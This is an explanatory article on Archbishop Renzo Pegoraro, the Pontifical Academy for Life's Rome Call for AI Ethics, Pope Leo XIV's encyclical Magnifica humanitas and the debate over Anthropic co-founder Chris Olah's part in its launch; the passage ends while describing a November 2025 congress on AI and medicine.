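# Renzo Pegoraro and the Pontifical Academy for Life on AI ethics under Pope Leo XIV

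## Who is Renzo Pegoraro, and what work on AI did he take over?

Renzo Pegoraro (born 4 June 1959) is an Italian physician, Catholic archbishop and bioethicist. Since 27 May 2025 he has been president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank. Pope Leo XIV appointed him less than three weeks after becoming pope, and had already given artificial intelligence as one of his reasons for taking the name Leo. The Academy already had an AI programme when Pegoraro took over. He had been the Academy's second-in-command since 2011, and in those years it held assemblies on robots and AI and launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed in 2020.

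### The Academy and the weight of its statements

John Paul II founded the Academy in February 1994. Its first president, the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, died within weeks. In *The Mystery of Life*, Pope John Paul II (1994) gave the Academy the task of studying "the principal problems of law and biomedicine" that bear on the protection of life, and of training and informing people about them. This founding document does not mention computers. For its first two decades, the Academy worked mostly on abortion, euthanasia, procreation and gene therapy.

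Two decades later, Pope Francis (2016), in *Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, kept the defence of human life as the objective but added to the subjects the Academy studies. The additions were the care of people at different stages of life, respect between the sexes and between generations, and a quality of life that "integrates material and spiritual values". He set all of this within a "human ecology", meaning the balance between people and the rest of creation. AI is not on this list either, but a body responsible for the quality of human life can take up AI much more easily than one responsible for law and biomedicine.

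Francis also changed the academy's membership. Members had previously served for life, and Lejeune had drafted a declaration for them to sign, affirming that every human being is a person from the formation of the embryo (Catholic News Agency, 2022). Francis replaced life membership with renewable five-year terms and dropped the declaration. Most of the 139 sitting members lost their places, though 28 former members returned in 2017. Members can now belong to any religion, provided they commit themselves to principles on life and dignity interpreted in line with the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. A member who publicly and deliberately contradicts those principles can lose the seat. Gervasini, in *Leader of Pontifical Academy for Life offers overview of academy*, reported Pegoraro's count of the non-Catholic members in May 2026: two Jews, one Muslim and two Greek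 Orthodox, in an academy of roughly 160. Conservative Catholics objected to much of this, and their objections continued after Pegoraro took office.

Francis gave the Academy a "primarily scientific role". It studies, trains people, and passes its results to Church leaders, medical institutions and the public, but its statutes don't let it define what Catholics must believe. The 2016 statutes provide for an ecclesiastical counsellor to make sure that the Academy's statements agree with doctrine, but the post is left vacant whenever the president or the chancellor is a cleric. Both were clerics throughout the years when the Academy took up AI, so under these rules no separate official was in charge of that check.

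A 2022 dispute showed how little authority an Academy publication can have, even over the Academy's own members. The Vatican had published a book from an Academy seminar in which one participant discussed whether contraception might sometimes be legitimate. Elena Postigo, a bioethicist and Academy member, objected that the book was "not an official statement" and only recorded what twenty people had said. She was distancing herself from a text she disliked, and a seminar volume has less authority than a declaration in the Academy's name. But the distinction between official statements and other texts also applies to AI. The Rome Call has less authority than a papal encyclical (a formal letter of teaching to the whole Church), and an interview with the Academy's president has less than either.

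Leo XIV signed new statutes for the Academy on 27 February 2026. The passages quoted in *Papal boost to the Pontifical Academy for Life* (Otamendi, 2026) keep its purpose, scientific role and openness to members of any religion almost word for word. The main change is a new class of "supporters", whom the Academy's council appoints for three years at a time to help with its activities. Aleteia (2026) judged the changes marginal, which seems right.

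### A physician in the Academy's second chair

Pegoraro studied medicine before bioethics. He earned his degree in medicine and surgery from the University of Padua on 12 November 1985, according to the official curriculum vitae in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2025). He then entered the seminary, became a priest of the diocese of Padua in 1989, and earned a licentiate (a postgraduate Church degree) in moral theology from the Gregorian University in Rome in 1990. He later earned an advanced diploma in bioethics.

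Pegoraro lectured in bioethics in northern Italy and ran the Lanza Foundation in Padua, a centre for ethics, bioethics and environmental ethics. From 2000 he taught nursing ethics at the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome. He also led two European professional societies, one for the philosophy of medicine and one for centres of medical ethics. Crux (2025) described him as well regarded among secular colleagues, partly because he did not play up being a priest. His CV contains nothing on computing. He discusses AI as a medical ethicist, and his experience is most relevant to its use in hospitals.

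On 1 September 2011 Pegoraro became chancellor of the Academy, the official who helps the president run it and can stand in for him. He held the post for almost fourteen years under two presidents, the Spanish psychiatrist and priest Ignacio Carrasco de Paula and, from 2016, the Italian archbishop Vincenzo Paglia.

The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026) records that on 25 March 2026 Leo XIV named Pegoraro, who was already president of the academy, titular bishop of Gabi with the personal title of archbishop. A titular bishop holds the rank of bishop but has no working diocese to govern. Pegoraro was ordained on 21 June in Padua, at a shrine where he had volunteered as a seminarian, giving medical care to people with disabilities, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin ordains Pontifical Academy for Life’s president to the episcopate*.

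### How Paglia brought AI into the Academy

The Academy began working on AI under Paglia. He devoted the 2019 general assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, to the ethics of robots, and the 2020 assembly to artificial intelligence. He traced the mandate to Francis, who in *Humana Communitas*, a letter for the Academy's 25th anniversary, had urged it to address new technologies.

Paglia also brought in people who knew the field. Vatican News (2021) reported that the pope's new appointments to the Academy that year included Paolo Benanti, a friar who taught moral theology and neuroethics at the Gregorian, and Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of industrial engineering in Pisa. Paglia and Pegoraro welcomed the appointments in a joint statement. The Academy already had its best-known text on AI by then.

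### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The first signatories signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. Christus Liberat (2024) lists five: the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) and Italy's ministry of innovation. Fortune (2020) noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. The networking company Cisco signed later.

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long, and much of its language comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than from theology. That must have made it easier for a software company or a government ministry to sign. After an introduction, it covers three areas.

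Under *ethics*, the Rome Call requires that technology include everyone, serve the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet if it is to count as real progress. It mentions sustainable food systems, a natural concern for the FAO. It also requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine, a rule that has since become familiar from AI regulation.

The part on *education* calls for curricula that join the humanities to science and technology. It also says that older people should still be able to use offline services during the transition to digital ones, and that AI should help people with disabilities learn and work.

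Under *rights*, the drafters propose a "duty of explanation". A person affected by an automated decision should be able to learn the logic behind it and the system's purpose. Explaining the logic does not necessarily reveal the purpose. A bank, for example, could explain exactly how its software scored a loan applicant without disclosing what it had built the software to maximise. The drafters also want new regulation for technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition.

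The text closes with six principles. The website of the Rome Call carries a shorter version, and the two do not quite match.

| Principle | 2020 text | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must, in principle, be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand them |
| Inclusion | The needs of all human beings count, so that everyone can benefit | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
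| Responsibility ("accountability" on the website) | Designers and deployers must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | No creating bias or acting on it | No creating biases or following them |
| Reliability | Systems must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

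The two versions differ widely on transparency. A company could make a system explainable "in principle" with a technical account that only specialists can follow, but a system that everyone can understand is much harder to build. The website's wording on accountability is also firmer, since it rules out the excuse that the machine decided. The reliability principle means almost nothing in either version until someone specifies how often a system may fail and at what.

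The Call names its approach "algor-ethics", now usually written algorethics. It defines the term as "ethics by design", meaning that developers should work from ethical principles at the very start of an algorithm's development instead of reviewing the finished product. If a hospital ordered software to rank patients for treatment, for example, then before coding began its staff and the developers would settle which patients the data might leave out, who answers for a wrong ranking, and how a doctor can question it. A few lines on, the Call uses the word more loosely, for the ethical use of AI in general, and later speakers have tended to follow that sense.

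The drafters hoped that politicians, UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies, researchers, universities and non-governmental organisations would reach a consensus on which principles go into the design. Oddly, companies are not on that list, although two of the first five signatories were companies and companies write most of the algorithms.

Signing the Call creates no legal duty. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. The wording on the website is stronger, as signatories "commit to follow and comply" with the principles, but this is still a voluntary promise. The text has no clause on audits, complaints or penalties, and it names no body that a harmed user could turn to. *Fortune* expected critics to find the Call vague, impractical and short of enforcement mechanisms, as they had found similar charters. It also noted that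 Microsoft and IBM belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group whose critics accused it of using its influence to weaken regulation.

The suspicion is fair, but the Call only partly supports it. The Call says that legal regulation is in some cases indispensable, so a company that signed it at least endorsed the idea of binding rules. However, it does not require signatories to show whether they then built any product differently.

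### From the Call to converging technologies

Paglia spent the following years broadening support for the Call. On its first anniversary, he called for a "new alliance between research, science and ethics" and spoke of an open channel to the other monotheistic religions (Vatican News, 2021). Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Call in January 2023. Paglia announced that other world religions would sign in Hiroshima the next year, and that several universities had joined.

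In February 2023 he gave the general assembly a broader theme, "converging technologies". The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly* (2023) records how he, Pegoraro and two invited scholars explained it. The term covers biotechnology, nanotechnology, information technology and brain science when they are used together. A speaker from LUMSA University in Rome gave the example of a brain-computer interface, which can let a paralysed patient communicate but might also boost a healthy person's mental abilities. Because the same device could serve both treatment and enhancement, a rule written for one use will not easily fit the other.

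Paglia argued that the Academy should take all this on because human beings had become able to destroy themselves, first with nuclear weapons, then through the ecological crisis, and now with new technologies. He recalled the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro telling an earlier assembly that today's humanity was the last organic generation and that the next would be synthetic. Paglia said birth and death remained crucial themes for the Academy, but humanity as a whole was now at stake. Pegoraro, who spoke after him in drier terms, described benefits for health, the environment and the fight against poverty, raised "some concerns", and asked for up-to-date legislation and better public education.

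Roger Strand of the University of Bergen made the most awkward contribution. He argued that ethics committees protect the people who take part in a research project, but that their influence mostly ends when the project does. They have little control over how the results later affect society, because markets, politics and the pursuit of growth shape that. He thought guidelines struggled for the same reason, and he warned against quick fixes. Strand did not mention the Rome Call, but his argument plainly applies to it, because principles for designers do not change the commercial pressures they work under.

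The Vatican's fullest statement on AI before Leo's election was *Antiqua et nova*, a note of January 2025. It was the joint work of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, rather than the Academy. Dicasteries are the Vatican's equivalent of ministries. *Antiqua et nova* distinguishes artificial from human intelligence, arguing that an AI system performs tasks, while human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives in relationships and seeks the truth. The Rome Call sets out how developers should behave and barely covers this difference. Pegoraro has treated the note as a companion to the Academy's work. In a written interview for Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, he recommended it as a reflection on human nature that offers criteria for judging technology.

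### The appointment of May 2025

Paglia turned 80 in April 2025. He had offered his resignation at 75, as Church law requires, but Francis had asked him to stay until 80 (Wooden, 2025, *Pope appoints Renzo Pegoraro president of the Academy for Life*). Francis died that April, leaving Leo to choose Paglia's successor.

Journalists interpreted the appointment in two ways. Religion News Service's headline said that Pope Leo XIV wanted to prioritize AI and was using the Academy to do it. *Crux* thought the appointment was routine, since popes often promote the deputy when the head of a Vatican office retires, and suspected that Francis had arranged it before his death. *Crux*'s reading is more convincing, because everyone knew when the vacancy would come and Pegoraro was the obvious candidate. When Catholic News Service asked him that July what guidance he had received, he spoke of continuing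 the dialogue with experts, the beginning and end of life, and fairness in health care. He mentioned technology only as part of a difficult landscape.

*Crux* suggested that Leo's choice of the next chancellor would reveal more about his plans. In 2026 he chose Andrea Ciucci, a priest from Milan and general secretary of the RenAIssance Foundation. Rosary Team's *Pope Leo names Father Andrea Ciucci chancellor of Pontifical Academy for Life* describes the foundation as a Vatican institution that promotes an ethical perspective on AI. Ciucci's appointment is better evidence of papal interest in AI than Pegoraro's promotion.

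In his statement of 27 May 2025, Pegoraro said he wanted to continue "along the lines of the themes and methodology developed in recent years", with an international and interreligious membership. He singled out global bioethics (which looks at health together with its social and environmental conditions), dialogue with the sciences, artificial intelligence and biotechnologies, and respect for human life at every stage. He told Religion News Service much the same and mentioned a conference on AI and medicine that the Academy was already planning for November.

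## Why does Pope Leo XIV compare AI with the industrial revolution?

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Leo XIV (2025) told the cardinals that he had chosen his name for several reasons, but mainly because of *Rerum novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII addressed "the social question" of the first industrial age. He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". He did not expand on the comparison, and spent much more of the address on Pope Francis and the Second Vatican Council.

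Leo XIV's comparison was mostly about the Church. An earlier pope had faced a sudden change in how people worked and decided he had to speak about it, and Leo thought he was in the same position. He was not making a claim about economic history or predicting what AI would do to wages or output.

### What Leo XIII did in 1891

People in the nineteenth century called the poverty and unrest of industrial workers the "social question". In *Rerum Novarum* ("of new things"), Leo XIII wrote that governments had abolished the old craft guilds without replacing them, so each worker faced his employer alone. A few very rich men, he said, had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

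He spent the next dozen paragraphs attacking the socialist remedy. He argued that a worker who buys land with his savings has only changed the form of his wages, so abolishing private property would rob the people it was supposed to help. He also rejected the idea that rich and poor are natural enemies. He said workers had to do the work they had agreed to and refrain from violence, while employers had to respect each worker's dignity and not work anyone beyond their strength.

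Leo XIII also backed the right to form unions and held that moral limits apply to the market. His teaching on wages was probably the most influential part. The pope wrote that if a man accepts harsh terms because he fears something worse and no employer will offer better, he is a victim of force and injustice, even though he agreed. Ryan (1911) noted in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* entry *Rerum Novarum* that the doctrine was centuries old but that nobody had stated it before with "such precision and authority".

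Catholics usually date their social doctrine, the Church's teaching on work, the economy, politics and peace, from this letter. It suits Leo XIV as a model because Leo XIII accepted that factories were there to stay and asked what their owners owed their workers.

### From the name to the encyclical

After Leo's speech to the cardinals, commentators expected his first major teaching document to deal with AI, according to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, a reader's guide to the encyclical. He signed the encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum novarum*, and presented it on 25 May.

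In his speech that day, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) went further, calling AI a transformation of similar magnitude to the one Leo XIII saw, "with perhaps even greater consequences". His reasons were that AI already affects decisions that shape how people live together and is "dramatically changing how war is waged". He also said he had heard of algorithms that block people's access to health care, jobs and security on the basis of prejudiced data.

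*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is similarly broad. The first two of its five chapters cover the history and principles of social doctrine, the third covers technology and AI, the fourth covers truth, work and freedom, and the fifth covers war and peace. Work, which was the whole subject of the 1891 letter, takes up about a third of one chapter.

### The argument about AI

Leo's case on AI in the encyclical starts from the claim that technology is never neutral (paragraph 9). In a third-chapter passage included in the University of Asia and the Pacific's *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, he rejects the view that a tool is neither good nor bad and only its user can be blamed. He argues that if a system treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people without any possibility of appeal, it is no longer a mere tool "to be used well", because it already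 contains a judgement about who matters. Anyone assessing it therefore has to look at its design and data as well as its purpose.

A city might buy software to detect benefit fraud that flags people who change address often. Even if officials use it honestly and for a good purpose, it will harm people in insecure housing most. The argument works well for systems like this, which sort people. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for thousands of purposes its makers never considered, although the makers still decide what it will refuse to do.

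Leo XIV also considers who designs the technology, and argues that power over it now lies largely with private, transnational companies (5, 95). He applies an old Catholic principle, the universal destination of goods, which holds that God intended the goods of the earth for everyone. In a passage quoted by Aleteia (2026), he extends it to knowledge and technology, saying that when these stay "concentrated in the hands of a few", without adequate sharing, they create an imbalance that contradicts the principle. Leo XIII also cited the principle, but mainly to show that it did not rule out private property. Leo XIV's use of it against concentrated ownership is compatible with that position, but the emphasis is very different.

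In paragraph 98, Leo describes these systems as more "cultivated" than "built", and poorly understood even by their designers. This is a fair account of modern AI. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but the procedure adjusts the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can yet interpret most of them.

In the next paragraph (99), Leo writes that AI systems imitate functions of intelligence without having experience. A chatbot can produce consoling words for a widow, but on Leo's account it has never lost anyone and feels nothing when it writes them. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican note of January 2025, had made much the same distinction. The encyclical restates it with the higher authority of a papal letter and, in *Aleteia*'s summary, concludes that AI cannot bear moral responsibility, which matters greatly when people give it power over others.

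So the responsibility has to rest with human beings, and paragraphs 104 to 107 of Leo's letter discuss which people are responsible and who oversees them. Leo wants clear responsibility at every stage of a system's development and use. He also wants governments to regulate AI companies, as McLellan (2026) reported in *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*. The Academy's Rome Call of 2020 had also asked for explanation and accountability, but companies could choose whether to commit to them. Leo's letter has no legal force either, but it adds the demand that somebody outside the company should have legal authority over it.

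The same concern for human responsibility appears in the paragraphs on weapons (198–200), which address human control. At the launch, Leo spoke of increasingly autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively".

### What "disarming" AI means

Leo's most quoted demand is that AI must be "disarmed" (110). He wants limits on AI in war, but he means a good deal more than that. Zambrano, an Italian critic of the launch, read the demand more narrowly, as a call not to put AI at the service of war.

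*Aleteia* summarises the paragraph as saying that to disarm AI is to free it from the logic of geopolitical and commercial competition, remove it from monopolistic control, and return it to the plurality of human cultures. By this definition, AI would still be "armed" if two or three companies controlled it and raced each other to release it, even if a government banned every autonomous weapon. In his launch speech, Leo XIV said more broadly that AI should be freed from ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

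Leo XIV (2025) had already used "disarm" in this sense four days after his election, in the speech *Let us disarm words and we will help to disarm the world*. He asked journalists to disarm communication of prejudice, resentment, fanaticism and hatred, a phrase he took from Francis. By disarming something, Leo means keeping it but removing its aggression. He quotes the speech in paragraph 214 of the encyclical, under a heading about the need to disarm words.

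At the launch he compared this with nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long supported. He said that any great technical power needs moral discernment and "public control", and that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. He also told his listeners not to fear AI, and said that disarming it would not be enough because people also had to build. He gave the example of Nehemiah, the biblical figure who gathered a discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem.

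Leo's nuclear comparison explains his moral point better than it explains what anyone should do. Inspectors can count warheads, and a state can dismantle them and keep its power stations. An AI model has no separate weapon to remove, because the same model may help a hospital draft letters and an army choose targets. Nor can inspectors detect "the logic of competition" by examining a data centre. Leo is clear about the direction, but he leaves governments to work out what a disarmed AI industry would look like and how to verify it.

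### How well the comparison holds up

The comparison between AI and the industrial revolution is strongest on concentrated private power. Leo XIII complained that the hiring of labour and the conduct of trade were in the hands of comparatively few people, and a reader could apply the sentence to AI companies almost unchanged. The main difference is geographic reach. A parliament in 1891 could pass a factory act for the factories on its own soil, but a company that trains a model in one country and sells it in a hundred is harder for any one country to govern.

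Both popes also had to justify speaking on these subjects, since a pope has no special knowledge of steel mills or neural networks. Leo XIII declared that people would find no practical solution without the Church and that all their striving would be "vain" if they left it out. Leo XIV's tone was much more modest. He asked "with humility and frankness" to be part of the conversation, and said the Church had no technical answers but could offer wisdom about the human person.

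The comparison with workers is weaker than it first seems, because the workers of 1891 had jobs and needed better pay and conditions. Leo XIII's remedies assumed that employers needed workers. He wrote that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". A union has bargaining power because the owner loses money when the machines stand idle, but a company that can hand the work to software loses far less. Leo XIII's teaching on wages also protects a man who must accept a bad offer but doesn't help one who gets no offer. *Magnifica humanitas* has a section on unemployment, so Leo XIV is aware of the problem. But if AI replaces labour on a large scale, he can't simply repeat the remedies of 1891, because they relied on employers and workers needing each other.

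Leo XIV is also writing earlier in the technology's spread than Leo XIII was. Factories had been spreading through Europe for about a century when *Rerum novarum* appeared, so Leo XIII could describe visible damage. Leo XIV published his letter three and a half years after ChatGPT brought AI to the general public. He has less evidence of how AI affects work, but a better chance of influencing those effects.

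The opacity of AI systems is newer still. The owner of a cotton mill knew how a loom worked, and an inspector could see that it lacked a guard. An inspector may not know what to look for in a system that its designers poorly understand. Leo XIII could tell employers their duties and assume they were able to carry them out, but a developer today might sincerely want a model to treat people fairly and be unable to tell whether it does.

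War is a less clear difference between AI and the industrial revolution, which also transformed warfare, with the machine gun and mass-produced artillery. But *Rerum novarum* was about capital and labour, and the industrial weapons of its day still needed a person to aim them. Autonomous weapons raise the question of whether anyone makes the decision to kill, and to address it Leo XIV has to draw on the Church's later teaching on peace and nuclear arms. The industrial revolution gives him a precedent for speaking and a good account of private power. It helps him much less with automated decisions about people's lives and the conduct of war, the two things he named at the launch as making AI's consequences so serious.

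### The launch and the argument over Chris Olah

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to *McLellan*. The Vatican normally presents encyclicals in its press room, where a few officials and guests answer reporters' questions, PBS explained before the event. This time it used its main auditorium. The main presenters were Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny, who head the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for human development. The other speakers were the theologians Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

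Olah was an odd guest for the occasion. Fortune (2026) described him as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire. He leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) began by admitting that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He said the world therefore needs critics who are free of those pressures. He confirmed the pope's description of AI models, saying they are "grown" rather than engineered like a bridge. He also said there was a real possibility that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, and that no mechanism existed for sharing the gains with poorer countries.

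The day after the launch, Zambrano (2026), in *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo* ("The pope and the atheist billionaire"), asked where ethics ended and marketing began. He wrote that it was as if Leo XIII had presented his encyclical alongside Krupp, the cannon manufacturer, or Paul VI had presented his letter against contraception with the makers of the first pill. He would have accepted an outside guest at a conference, but he thought that inviting Anthropic to the official presentation of an encyclical gave it an advantage over its competitors and might leave some bishops believing that Claude was a more Catholic AI than the others. He also pointed to Anthropic's agreement with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, which conflicted with a call to disarm. He acknowledged that the company opposes the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans.

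Leo thanked Olah for coming and accepted, in the Church's name, Olah's invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". He said it was a sign of hope that people with such differences could listen to one another, and that it showed the gravity of the moment. A senior Vatican source told McLellan that the Church did not usually invite outsiders and that doing so expressed a desire to take a fuller part in the dialogues already under way. Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, said technology leaders had asked for partnership because their own work worried them, and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible". The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* quotes Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist, who thought Olah was probably the right person to choose from the industry.

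These are good reasons for talking to AI companies, but they don't fully answer Zambrano's objection, which was about the occasion and the favouring of one company. Leo did not say in his speech why he had chosen Anthropic over its competitors. The Vatican and Anthropic already had ties, since Anthropic lists Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Vatican's education and culture department, among the contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour. But Zambrano's comparison with Krupp is unfair in one respect. Leo XIII had insisted that owners and workers were not natural enemies and had addressed employers directly, although he never invited one of them to speak.

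Hale's *NYT* (2026), a newsletter post about a *New York Times* investigation, reported that Olah saw an advance copy of the pope's letter days before the launch and proposed pulling out because of what the letter said about AI consciousness. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) carried the same story. According to Hale, the pope held his ground, and Anthropic later lobbied his advisers. The National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* reported that many bishops had received only short summaries before publication, some of them cartoon-style infographics. If the *Times* report is right, Olah, who is an atheist, read the letter before those bishops did.

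The disagreement showed slightly in Olah's remarks that day. He said his team finds evidence of introspection in AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He did not claim that the models feel anything, but said he didn't know what the findings meant and asked for "ongoing discernment". Leo had already written in his encyclical that AI imitates such functions without any experience behind them.

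## What does Pegoraro himself say about AI?

Pegoraro has said far less about AI than Leo XIV has, and he usually discusses it with patients in mind. He gave his fullest account in a lecture in January 2023, when he was the Academy's chancellor. As president he has discussed AI in two interviews, signed a statement on its use in medicine, and given a short speech on the day the pope launched *Magnifica humanitas*.

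### The lecture of January 2023

In *The Ethics of AI in the Care for Life*, an inaugural lecture for the bioethics school of Anáhuac University in Mexico, Pegoraro (2023) discussed three uses of AI: big data, the care of old people and the early detection of disease. He credited AI with finding cancers sooner, which allows earlier treatment. But he worried that it would split the patient into "mini-problems" and that doctors would lose sight of the whole person. He wanted machines used in elderly care to support the relationship between doctor and patient without replacing it, and he asked for extra caution because old people are often frail. On data he mostly asked questions, such as who owns the information and what kind of consent a hospital needs before using it.

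In the more philosophical half of the lecture, Pegoraro argued that people describe machines in misleading terms taken from human experience. A computer, he said, has "no memory but record, no decision but a logical calculation". He attributed ethical autonomy only to human beings, because they can question the criteria by which they decide, an ability he called critical self-reflection. He referred his listeners to Sinibaldi, Gastmans and Yáñez's *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era*, a journal article he had helped to write.

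Despite these concerns, Pegoraro was not hostile to the technology. He described Christian ethics as "fundamentally confident and welcoming of innovation", but complained that ethics moves more slowly than science. He also presented algorethics, the Rome Call's "ethics by design", as a way to guide the technology rather than restrain it.

### From patients' data to the companies that hold it

The biggest change since 2023 is in how he talks about data. In the lecture, he treated ownership of data as a question of privacy and consent, but by July 2025 he also treated it as a question of power. That month, Catholic News Service asked him for the most urgent bioethical issue and the biggest AI issue. He named the same issue for both, the management of data and what the "Big Companies" want it for. He said that the wealth of big industries is now the data people put on the internet themselves,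 and that technology can provide "terrible tools for control and manipulation".

His remedy was a worldwide public debate and "a grand coalition aimed at the respect of data". He thought the work of the European Union and the United Nations was not enough. He did not say who would belong to the coalition or what it would do, and a campaign for a treaty would be very different from a group of hospitals that agree on terms for sharing records. His position is also somewhat awkward because in 2023 he had spoken warmly of Microsoft and IBM as partners in creating an ethical culture around AI, and the interview's editors listed Microsoft among the big companies he now had in mind. A company can be both a partner and part of the problem, but Pegoraro has not explained how the Academy should deal with such a company.

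He called the progress in robots that care for the elderly or disabled "extraordinary" and said that the sick person's needs come first. If technology became an end in itself, he said, society would fall into a "technocracy". Asked how young people can learn to make ethical choices about technology, he said that smartphones had already reached very young children and were affecting their cognitive function. He wanted help for families and a bigger role for schools.

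Religion News Service reported in 2025 that Pegoraro, describing the Rome Call, stressed AI for the betterment of humanity and opposed its use in the military. "We must ensure that AI keeps a human-centered approach," he added. The military remark is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is unclear whether he meant only weapons or any military use of software. In the July interview, he objected to war as a doctor, arguing that weapons use up resources the world needs to keep people alive.

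On 25 May 2026, the day of the encyclical's launch, Pegoraro opened a conference on ageing populations and changing jobs at the Lateran Palace in Rome. The Academy had organised it with the regional branch of Deloitte, the consulting firm. The Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) reproduces the Vatican News report of his speech. Pegoraro said that discussing these changes means "asking who is guiding these processes, according to which criteria", and how they affect the most vulnerable. Drawing on the encyclical, he said that technology is never neutral once it enters deeply into work and care, and that the current debate gave the Rome Call "very strong confirmation".

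Work and governance were new subjects for him, at least at this length, and he drew on the pope's text to discuss them. He also returned to older themes, saying that innovation must not reduce the person to "a function, a data point, or a performance", which is very close to what he had feared for patients in 2023.

### Why an academy for life studies AI

Pegoraro justifies the academy's interest in AI by appealing to global bioethics, an approach he credits to Pope Francis. He told Religion News Service that it brings bioethics "into the contexts where people are living", including the environmental, economic and social factors that affect life and health. A newborn's chances of survival, for example, depend on the doctor's skill, but also on whether the mother had clean water and the family could reach a hospital. If software now influences who gets an appointment or a loan, it is one of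 those factors, and an academy concerned with human life has a reason to study it.

This is a good reason to include AI, but it seems to exclude little, since housing and tax policy also affect health. The Academy cannot use global bioethics alone to decide how much time to spend on AI and how much on abortion, and many of its critics care about how it divides that time.

Conservative Catholics complained during Paglia's presidency that the Academy had drifted from its original focus on abortion and euthanasia. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo appoints new head at divided Pontifical Academy for Life* (2025) lists the main disputes. Besides the seminar book on contraception, they include a 2022 tweet from the Academy's account that suggested the papal ban on contraception was not infallible. Conservative scholars then organised a conference to defend the ban. Francis also appointed to the Academy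 Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who had publicly supported abortion rights. Paglia outlined conditions for an Italian law on assisted suicide, while saying he personally opposed the practice. In 2024 the Academy published a short lexicon that loosened the rules on feeding patients in a vegetative state. Some members hoped for a return to the more conservative style of Cardinal Elio Sgreccia, who led the Academy from 2005 to 2008.

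That list does not include AI. The critics disliked the change of subject, but they objected much more to what the Academy published about contraception and dying.

Pegoraro's reply to critics deals mostly with the Academy's shift in topics. Abortion and euthanasia "are two challenges facing the church", he told Religion News Service. "But there are also others." He named Western individualism as one, and argued that autonomy deserves respect but is "relational", since people are responsible for one another's health. He called criticism "unavoidable" on such delicate topics. His only answer to the charge about doctrine was that the Academy followed the path laid out by the papal Magisterium. When Catholic News Service asked how he would reassure Catholics who want only members and speakers in line with Church teaching, he replied that the Academy had always been a place of study and dialogue.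 Asked in the same interview about abortion, IVF, contraception and the end of life, he talked about palliative care.

Palliative care seems to be one of his top priorities. He wants the Academy to inform people about it and help spread it, especially in countries that allow assisted suicide or are debating it. He rejects both euthanasia and aggressive treatment that only prolongs suffering. He said that doctors and families must judge case by case whether to feed patients in a vegetative state, which will not have satisfied opponents of the lexicon. An Italian news item from June 2026, which survives in Zazoom's *Pro vita mons Pegoraro Pontificia Accademia Vita* (2026), reported that he urged people to choose life from the womb to the hospital bed.

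Pegoraro said in July 2025 that the Academy's main yearly meeting, the general assembly planned for February 2026, would address the sustainability of health systems, with examples from five continents. He wanted it to end with a strong call for health care in places that lack water, food and basic treatment. A separate congress three months earlier would address AI.

### The congress on AI and medicine

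The Academy and the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations (FIAMC) held that congress in Rome from 10 to 12 November 2025. *AI and Medicine, the challenge of Human Dignity* (Holy See Press Office, 2025) lists 26 speakers in four sessions over two days, followed by a final document and an audience with the pope. *Pope asks for extra care when using AI in medicine* (Wooden, 2025) reports that participants looked at how doctors use AI to diagnose patients, read X-rays, tailor treatment and summarise research.

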